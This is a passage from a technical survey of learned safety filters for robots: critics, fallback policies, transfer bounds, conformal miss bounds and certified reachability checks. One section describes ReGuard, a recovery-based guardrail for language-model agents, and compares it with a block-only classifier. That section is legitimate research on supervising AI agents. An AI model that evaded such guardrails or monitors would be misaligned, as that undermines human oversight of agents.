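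This may be what happened with the bags of M&M's, which were stiffer than the Skittles bags in the training data. Nakamura and colleagues replayed a movement known to cause spills and let their filter intervene. With one of the M&M's bags, the filter took over before any sweets fell out but could not prevent the spill. The researchers suspect that the vision network recognised the bag as similar to the Skittles bags, while the latent dynamics still predicted how a Skittles bag would behave.

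A fallback policy can make a failure less severe even when it doesn't prevent it, and a count of failed runs doesn't measure this benefit. Sweets spilled in four of the 15 filtered runs with the poor imitation policy. Three of those spills involved a single sweet, and the fourth involved 24% of the bag. Without the filter, the policy often spilled about 85% of the bag.

A filter that corrects actions still depends on the fallback policy. In the LatentCBF rule, the fallback action's score determines the minimum score that other actions need. Suppose the best available action would score 0.8, but a badly trained fallback policy proposes one that scores 0.3. The requirement drops from 0.59 to 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.24, and the action with a score of 0.45 now passes. Many of the candidates also lie between the task action and the fallback action, so a poor fallback policy puts them in the wrong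 part of the action space.

One safeguard is to test the fallback policy on its own, by starting the real machine in states that the critic rates as barely safe and counting failures. For the bag of sweets, this would waste some sweets, but it would test the critic's ratings directly.

### The same filter for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as clicking a button on a website. Developers often add a guardrail, a second model that flags and blocks harmful outputs. Such a guardrail resembles a safety filter whose only fallback is to stop. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that blocking can itself be dangerous, for example if an agent stops steering a moving car.

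Pandya and colleagues' guardrail, ReGuard, is a safety filter with a critic and a fallback policy. A language model assigns a score to every possible next token (a word or part of one). They retrained a small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, so that these scores became Q-values. In the driving task, the model reads a text description of the car's surroundings and answers with one of three letters, for left, straight on or right. Each letter's score is the safety value of its action, and the fallback is the action with the highest score.

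ReGuard learns the latent state, but not the failure set or the dynamics. It was trained in simulators that supplied the true margin, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget. For driving, the team used the discounted reach-avoid target with γ = 0.99. They point out that many tasks for such agents have no simulator that reports outcomes reliably.

When the fallback policy drove the simulated car by itself, it reached the goal safely in 77% of runs. A network trained on the car's exact state did so in 85%, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did so in 40%. GPT-5 was the best of five general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025 that had no training for the task.

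The critic approved 99% of the actions that its fallback policy could recover from, but flagged only 56% of those that ended in failure under the fallback policy. Pandya and colleagues conclude that it overestimates the fallback policy's ability to recover. The overestimate can't come from a world model, because none was used, or from discounting, which makes reach-avoid values too low. So a critic can overestimate its fallback policy even when both learn from the true dynamics.

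ReGuard also supervised three language models of different sizes as they drove. It was compared with a guardrail that was modelled on LlamaGuard, an existing safety classifier, and trained to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate crash. That guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it stopped the car. Its success rate was no higher than without a guardrail. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models and was not retrained for any of them.

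Adding a recovery policy to the LlamaGuard-style classifier helped little, even though one such policy reached the goal in 82% of runs when it drove from the start. The classifier looked only one step ahead and often switched to the recovery policy too late to avoid a crash.

In a shopping task, the agent could remove up to five items before checkout to bring a cart under $50. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the small model without the new training succeeded with five. A difference of two carts out of eight is very weak evidence about either method.

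In the last experiment, ReGuard could only advise a human driver, played by another language model. It gave advice when the driver's intended action scored too low. The advice raised safe arrivals from 45% to 64% and cut failures from 55% to 25%. With a driver who followed advice only if it sounded urgent, safe arrivals rose from 26% to 42%, and 57% of runs still failed. ReGuard intervened on 62% of steps with the first driver and 72% with the second. Its prompt already contained the correct steering direction, which the team had computed from the car's exact state, so the experiment tested how well ReGuard could persuade a driver, not whether it could find the safe action.

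## Which formal guarantees are lost and what replaces them

The latent filters in these experiments come with no proof that the robot will avoid failure, although the classical filter they imitate does.

### The theorem, line by line

The induction argument for the perfect filter works for any set C that contains no failures and that the robot never leaves under the fallback policy. If the robot starts in C and the filter replaces every task action that would take it out of C, the robot never fails. Wang and colleagues give the theorem in this general form. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) applies it to more complicated tasks, where a failure is any history after which the robot can no longer meet the task's specification.

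The proof has five lines, and learning puts each of them in doubt:

1. *The robot starts in C.* A latent filter knows only z, and the encoder may give a safe start and a doomed one the same z. No later decision can make up for a bad start. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that from outside the largest safe set, no policy can stay safe forever with certainty.
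2. *Every accepted action leads back into C.* The filter checks a predicted next state or a Q-value. The world model may predict the wrong state, and the critic may overrate the right one.
3. *Every fallback action leads back into C.* The fallback policy learned to recover in the world model, so its recoveries may not work on the real robot.
4. *No state in C is a failure.* If the failure classifier has missed some kind of spill, C contains spills, and the robot can fail without the filter ever intervening.
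5. *The same argument applies at every later step.* This works only if the earlier lines hold with certainty. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of an error, a robot making 15 decisions per second would have a 59% chance of at least one error per minute.

The theorem holds for any C that meets its conditions, even an inexact one, so a critic that is too pessimistic makes the filter more restrictive but not less safe. The guarantee can also hold with a learned fallback policy. Yun and colleagues kept it because they had exact equations to simulate that policy and a proof for the region where its trajectories end. For the bag of sweets, nobody can confirm any of the first four lines.

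### Carrying a proof from the latent model to the robot

In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues work out when a proof about the latent model also holds for the real system. They start from a barrier function B on the latent state. According to the latent dynamics f_z, with the controller choosing the actions, B loses at most a fraction α of its value per step:

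B(f_z(z)) ≥ (1 − α) B(z).

If the model were exact, B would never turn negative. Let η be the largest distance, over all states in the region of interest, between the encoding of the true next state and the model's prediction. If B changes by at most L per unit of latent distance, the true next latent state z′ satisfies

B(z′) ≥ (1 − α) B(z) − Lη.

With L = 1, η = 0.05 and α = 0.5, each step can halve B and then subtract 0.05. Starting from 0.4, B could fall to 0.15, 0.025, −0.04 and −0.07, but it can't fall below −0.1. In general the lower limit is −Lη/α, because multiplying that value by 1 − α and subtracting Lη leaves it unchanged.

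The real system is therefore safe if every latent state with B ≥ −0.1 is safe. Lutkus and colleagues use a strict definition, under which a latent state is safe only if the encoder maps no failed state to it. A pan of wax looks much the same in a colour image just below 72 °C as just above it, so an encoder may map both to one latent state, which would then be unsafe.

Mootz and colleagues, in their paper on lossy encoders, allow a fiber to contain both safe and unsafe states but subtract a charge for it, the largest fiber defect D. If B is no higher than the true margin at the reference state of each fiber, then

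ℓ(x) ≥ −(Lη/α + D).

They prove this in continuous time, where α is a rate, but the formula is the same. With D = 0.2 and the other numbers as before, the floor is −(0.1 + 0.2) = −0.3.

This floor doesn't prove safety, because failure begins at zero. If the margin is a distance in metres, the bound would allow the robot to be 30 cm inside an obstacle. The designer can fix this by making the filter enforce B − 0.3 instead of B. Model error can then lower B − 0.3 to −0.1 at worst, so B is at least 0.2 and the true margin is at least 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.

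The shifted barrier is harder to enforce. From a state with B = 0.4, the original condition allows the latent model's next value to be as low as 0.2, but the shifted one requires at least 0.35. The designer has to check again that the controller can always meet the condition. If B is below 0.3 everywhere, the shifted barrier is negative everywhere and the bound is useless.

As in the earlier example with two state variables, D stays finite if the hidden part of the state decays, but slow decay can make D large. If the hidden part starts no larger than v₀, decays at rate a, and is pushed by at most κ, two states in one fiber are at most 2(v₀ + κ/a) apart. For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues give an exact criterion under some technical conditions: D is finite only if the margin doesn't depend on any hidden direction that grows by itself. An engineer who knows the system's matrices can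 check this before training.

### The bound on a cart and pole

Using the 60 small encoders for the cart and pole, Mootz and colleagues compared the highest value each encoder's barrier reached with the estimated total charge, Lη/α + D. At α = 4, the highest value exceeded the charge for 29 of the 30 encoders trained to keep the cart's position, and for none of the 29 plain encoders in the comparison.

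The plain encoders had an average model-error term of 0.20 and a median fiber defect of 0.80. These add up to 1, the highest value the margin can take on this track. For the safety-trained encoders, the corresponding figures were about 0.35 and 0.03. Only three of the 30 safety-trained encoders had a usable bound at α = 1, but all 30 did at α = 8. None of the plain encoders had a usable bound at any α tested.

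The thirtieth plain encoder was left out because its controller let the cart leave the track. When the cart reached the edge, where the true margin is zero, the encoder's barrier value was still 0.26.

Even the 29 usable bounds are estimates from samples, not certificates. A designer can measure prediction errors on recorded images, but η is the largest error over every true state in the region, and computing D also requires the true state. The theory assumes an encoder that uses only the present state, so it doesn't cover world models that carry information forward from earlier images.

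### Checking the learned policy by calculation

A designer who knows the dynamics can check the learned policy instead of proving the critic correct. Similarly, a predictive safety filter searches for a backup trajectory from the current state into a small set that the robot can stay in, without computing the whole safe set (*A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, 2026).

Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, check a policy trained for a reach-avoid problem. Their simpler method has four steps:

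1. Simulate the learned policy for up to T steps without disturbances, and record the states and actions.
2. Compute how far the real system could be from the simulated one after t steps of the same actions. If the start is off by at most ε_x and each disturbance is at most ε_d, the bound is Δ_t = L_xᵗ ε_x + (1 + L_x + … + L_xᵗ⁻¹) L_d ε_d, where L_x and L_d are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics for the state and the disturbance.
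3. Multiply Δ_t by the Lipschitz constants of the failure margin and the target margin, and subtract the results from the simulated margins.
4. Certify the start if the reduced target margin is positive at some step and the reduced failure margin is positive at every step up to then.

The certificate covers every starting state within ε_x of the simulated one, so the robot doesn't need a perfect estimate of its state. It also holds for every disturbance within the stated limit. If the learned policy is bad, the method certifies fewer starting states, but the ones it certifies are still safe.

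The bound grows quickly. With L_x = 1.05, ε_x = 0.01 and L_dε_d = 0.005, Δ_t is 0.13 after 15 steps, 0.38 after 30 and 1.95 after 60. Li and colleagues therefore also developed a tighter check based on second-order cone programming, a form of convex optimisation. Both checks ran at 10 Hz in their experiments, which used horizons of 15 and 30 steps.

In the experiments, the policy succeeded more often from starts in the certified set than from starts in the learned set. In one task, a small drone had to overtake another on the way to a gate. The policy succeeded in 88.9% of simulated runs from starts that the critic rated as successful, and in all runs from starts certified with the tighter check. In a simulated motorway task, the figures were 99.2% and 100%.

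Li and colleagues tested 50 certified starts on real drones and report that all of them succeeded. They excluded a few crashes caused by weak batteries or by sunlight interfering with the tracking cameras. These exclusions are reasonable for testing the mathematics, but they show that a certificate covers only the disturbances specified in it.

*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) pursues the related aim of formally bounding the error of learned reachable sets. Methods like these are hard to apply to camera images. Nobody knows a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics of sweets sliding in a soft bag, and a useful one may not exist when there is contact. Engineers can bound how fast a neural network's output changes with its input, but that bound applies only to the world model and not to the real bag. Simulating the fallback policy inside the world model likewise gives guarantees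 only about the model.

### A bound on missed hazards

In their paper on measuring conservatism, Mootz and colleagues prove a bound that requires neither equations nor the true state while the filter runs. Let C be the set of states from which the fallback policy avoids failure for H steps and ends in a condition it can safely hold forever. A hazard is an action that takes the robot out of C.

If the filter's threshold comes from conformal calibration on held-out hazards with a tolerated miss rate δ, and a new hazard is exchangeable with them, then:

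- the filter accepts the new hazard with probability at most δ;
- if the fallback policy is sound, a robot in C leaves C at the next step with probability at most δ.

The fallback policy is sound if, from any state in C, its next action leads to another state in C. Mootz and colleagues prove that this condition holds when the dynamics are deterministic and the fallback depends only on the state, because after one fallback action the robot can follow the rest of the planned recovery and then spend one more step in the final safe condition. In their maze, braking brought the ball to rest without a later contact in all 2,500 rollouts they checked. Nobody has such a proof for a fallback policy learned from images, so only the first part of the theorem applies to it.

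The labels are also hard to collect outside a simulator. Labeling a logged action means running the fallback policy after it and checking whether the system recovers. On a real arm, collecting 49 hazards for a 2% miss rate would mean at least 49 failed recoveries.

The bound applies to one hazard at a time, so the risk accumulates across hazards. The table shows this for fifty hazards whose scores are drawn independently from the same distribution as the calibration scores. The last two columns give the share of safe actions refused in the maze, with the separate safety encoder and with the planner's own latent state.

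| Tolerated miss rate | Held-out hazards required | Chance of at least one miss in fifty | Refused, safety encoder | Refused, planner's latent state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | up to 92% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| 2% | 49 | up to 64% | 16.1% | 30.2% |
| 1% | 99 | up to 39% | 20.5% | 40.2% |
| 0.5% | 199 | up to 22% | 24.7% | 55.5% |
| 0.2% | 499 | up to 10% | 28.0% | 66.8% |

A threshold ten times stricter is practical with the safety encoder, but with the planner's latent state it would make the filter reject two thirds of all safe actions.

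Hazards within one run are rarely independent. If fifty are nearly identical, the chance of missing at least one may stay close to 2%, but a filter that misses one will probably miss most of the others. Mootz and colleagues calibrated with only one hazard from each recorded episode, which avoids counting near-copies as separate evidence. The miss rate is also an average over all kinds of hazard, so it can be low even when the rate for one kind is much higher, as it was for the block in the maze.

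The logged actions in the maze were random, whereas a planner chooses actions that lead towards a goal. The hazards it encounters may therefore look different from those used for calibration, a problem Mootz and colleagues leave to future work. The theorem also bounds only the rate at which hazards are missed, so it doesn't predict how many of the planner's runs end in a collision.

The theorem covers a single proposal, so it does not extend to a filter that searches many candidates for the one that looks best. LatentCBF compares thousands of candidates. If 100 of them were hazardous and the filter missed each one independently with 2% probability, it would accept at least one about 87% of the time. The theorem also does not apply once the robot has left C, because it assumes that each proposal starts there.

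### Planning with a calibrated error

The method in *Pixels to Proofs*, by Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, plans the robot's actions so that the whole plan stays safe with a chosen probability, instead of filtering another policy's actions. It resembles the calculation by Li and colleagues, except that the disturbance is the world model's prediction error and the limit on that error comes from held-out recordings.

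The method has these parts:

- One network predicts the next latent state, and another estimates how large the prediction error is likely to be in each direction. The second network defines the shape of an ellipsoid around the prediction.
- Conformal calibration sets the size of the ellipsoid. For a plan of T steps and a total failure probability δ, each step may miss with probability δ/T. The chances of a miss at each step then add up to at most δ, even if the misses are not independent.
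- The planner chooses a path together with feedback rules that correct deviations from it. It also computes a tube, the region that contains every latent state the robot could reach if all errors stay within their ellipsoids.
- The whole tube must stay in the region that a learned classifier rates as safe. It must also stay in a familiar region of the latent space, fitted to held-out data.

A 20-step plan with δ = 5% allows a miss rate of 0.25% per step. At that rate, the ellipsoid is infinitely large unless there are at least 399 held-out transitions.

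The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all latent states and actions stay in their tubes. Unlike the bound on single hazards, it covers a whole plan, but it depends on more assumptions. The prediction errors during the plan must be exchangeable with those in the calibration data, and the planner could break this assumption because it chooses which states the robot visits. Nath and colleagues try to make the assumption plausible by calibrating on varied random rollouts. The tube also comes from a linear approximation of the latent dynamics around the plan, and the theorem's stated conditions don't separately account for that approximation's error.

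Staying in the tube also doesn't guarantee that the robot avoids failure. The classifier may rate an unsafe latent state as safe. Its threshold comes from a separate calibration on images that violate the constraint, and the theorem doesn't combine the classifier's miss rate with the probability of staying in the tube. If the encoder drops information that matters for safety, the robot can fail even when the tube contains the true latent state at every step.

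Nath and colleagues tested the planner in three simulated tasks, with 35 random start and goal pairs in each. An arm had to keep one joint within set limits, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 cm, and two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. The table gives the share of runs that satisfied the constraint.

| Task | Planner with tubes | Same constraints without tubes | Latent safety filter | No constraints |
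|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint limits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cube below 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Rope around obstacle | 100% | 69% | 37% | 54% |

The tubes made a large difference in the cube and rope tasks. The planner also reached the goal safely in 89% of rope runs and 94% of cube runs, so it wasn't respecting the constraint by standing still. But 35 runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 8%.

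The latent safety filter did worse than no filter in the rope task, and Nath and colleagues report that its critic failed to distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. They tested their own version of the filter on their own world model, so the result shows that such a filter can fail badly but not how often this happens.

The constraints were also easier to define than a spill, because the simulator could label each image. The team tested only unconstrained planning on real hardware. The planner takes 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step on a high-end graphics card, which is too slow for a task that needs 15 decisions per second. The version without tubes took almost as long, so most of the time goes into optimising the path.

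### When only tests are available

Most latent safety filters come with test results but no theorem about the real robot. If n independent runs produce no failure, a designer can rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that a robot spills sweets in fewer than one lift in a thousand would take about 3,000 lifts without a spill. The count has to start again if the filter changes after a failure.

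Such a test has an advantage over the conformal bounds because it covers the encoder, world model, classifier, critic and fallback policy together, and measures failures per run instead of errors in one component. It also requires less theory, since the only assumption is that later runs resemble the tests. That assumption is as easy to violate as exchangeability, because a new task policy or a stiffer bag is enough to break it.

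| Form of assurance | What it covers | What has to hold | Difficulty with camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical theorem | Every step, forever | Known state, dynamics and failure set; a fallback that never leaves C | All of these are learned |
| Transfer bound | Every step, down to a floor on the true margin | Limits on model error and fiber defect for all reachable states; a shifted barrier that the controller can enforce | Both limits refer to the true state |
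| Certified check | All starts near a simulated one, until the robot reaches the target | Known Lipschitz constants and disturbance limits, or an exact simulator | Neither exists for most contact tasks |
| Conformal miss bound | One hazard, on average | Exchangeable hazards; a sound fallback for the bound on leaving C | Task policies propose different actions from those in the recordings |
| Probabilistic latent plan | Latent states over one plan, with probability 1 − δ | Exchangeable prediction errors; a reliable classifier | The planner changes which states the robot visits |
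| Test results | Failure rate of the whole system | Later runs resemble the tests | Low failure rates take thousands of real runs to confirm |
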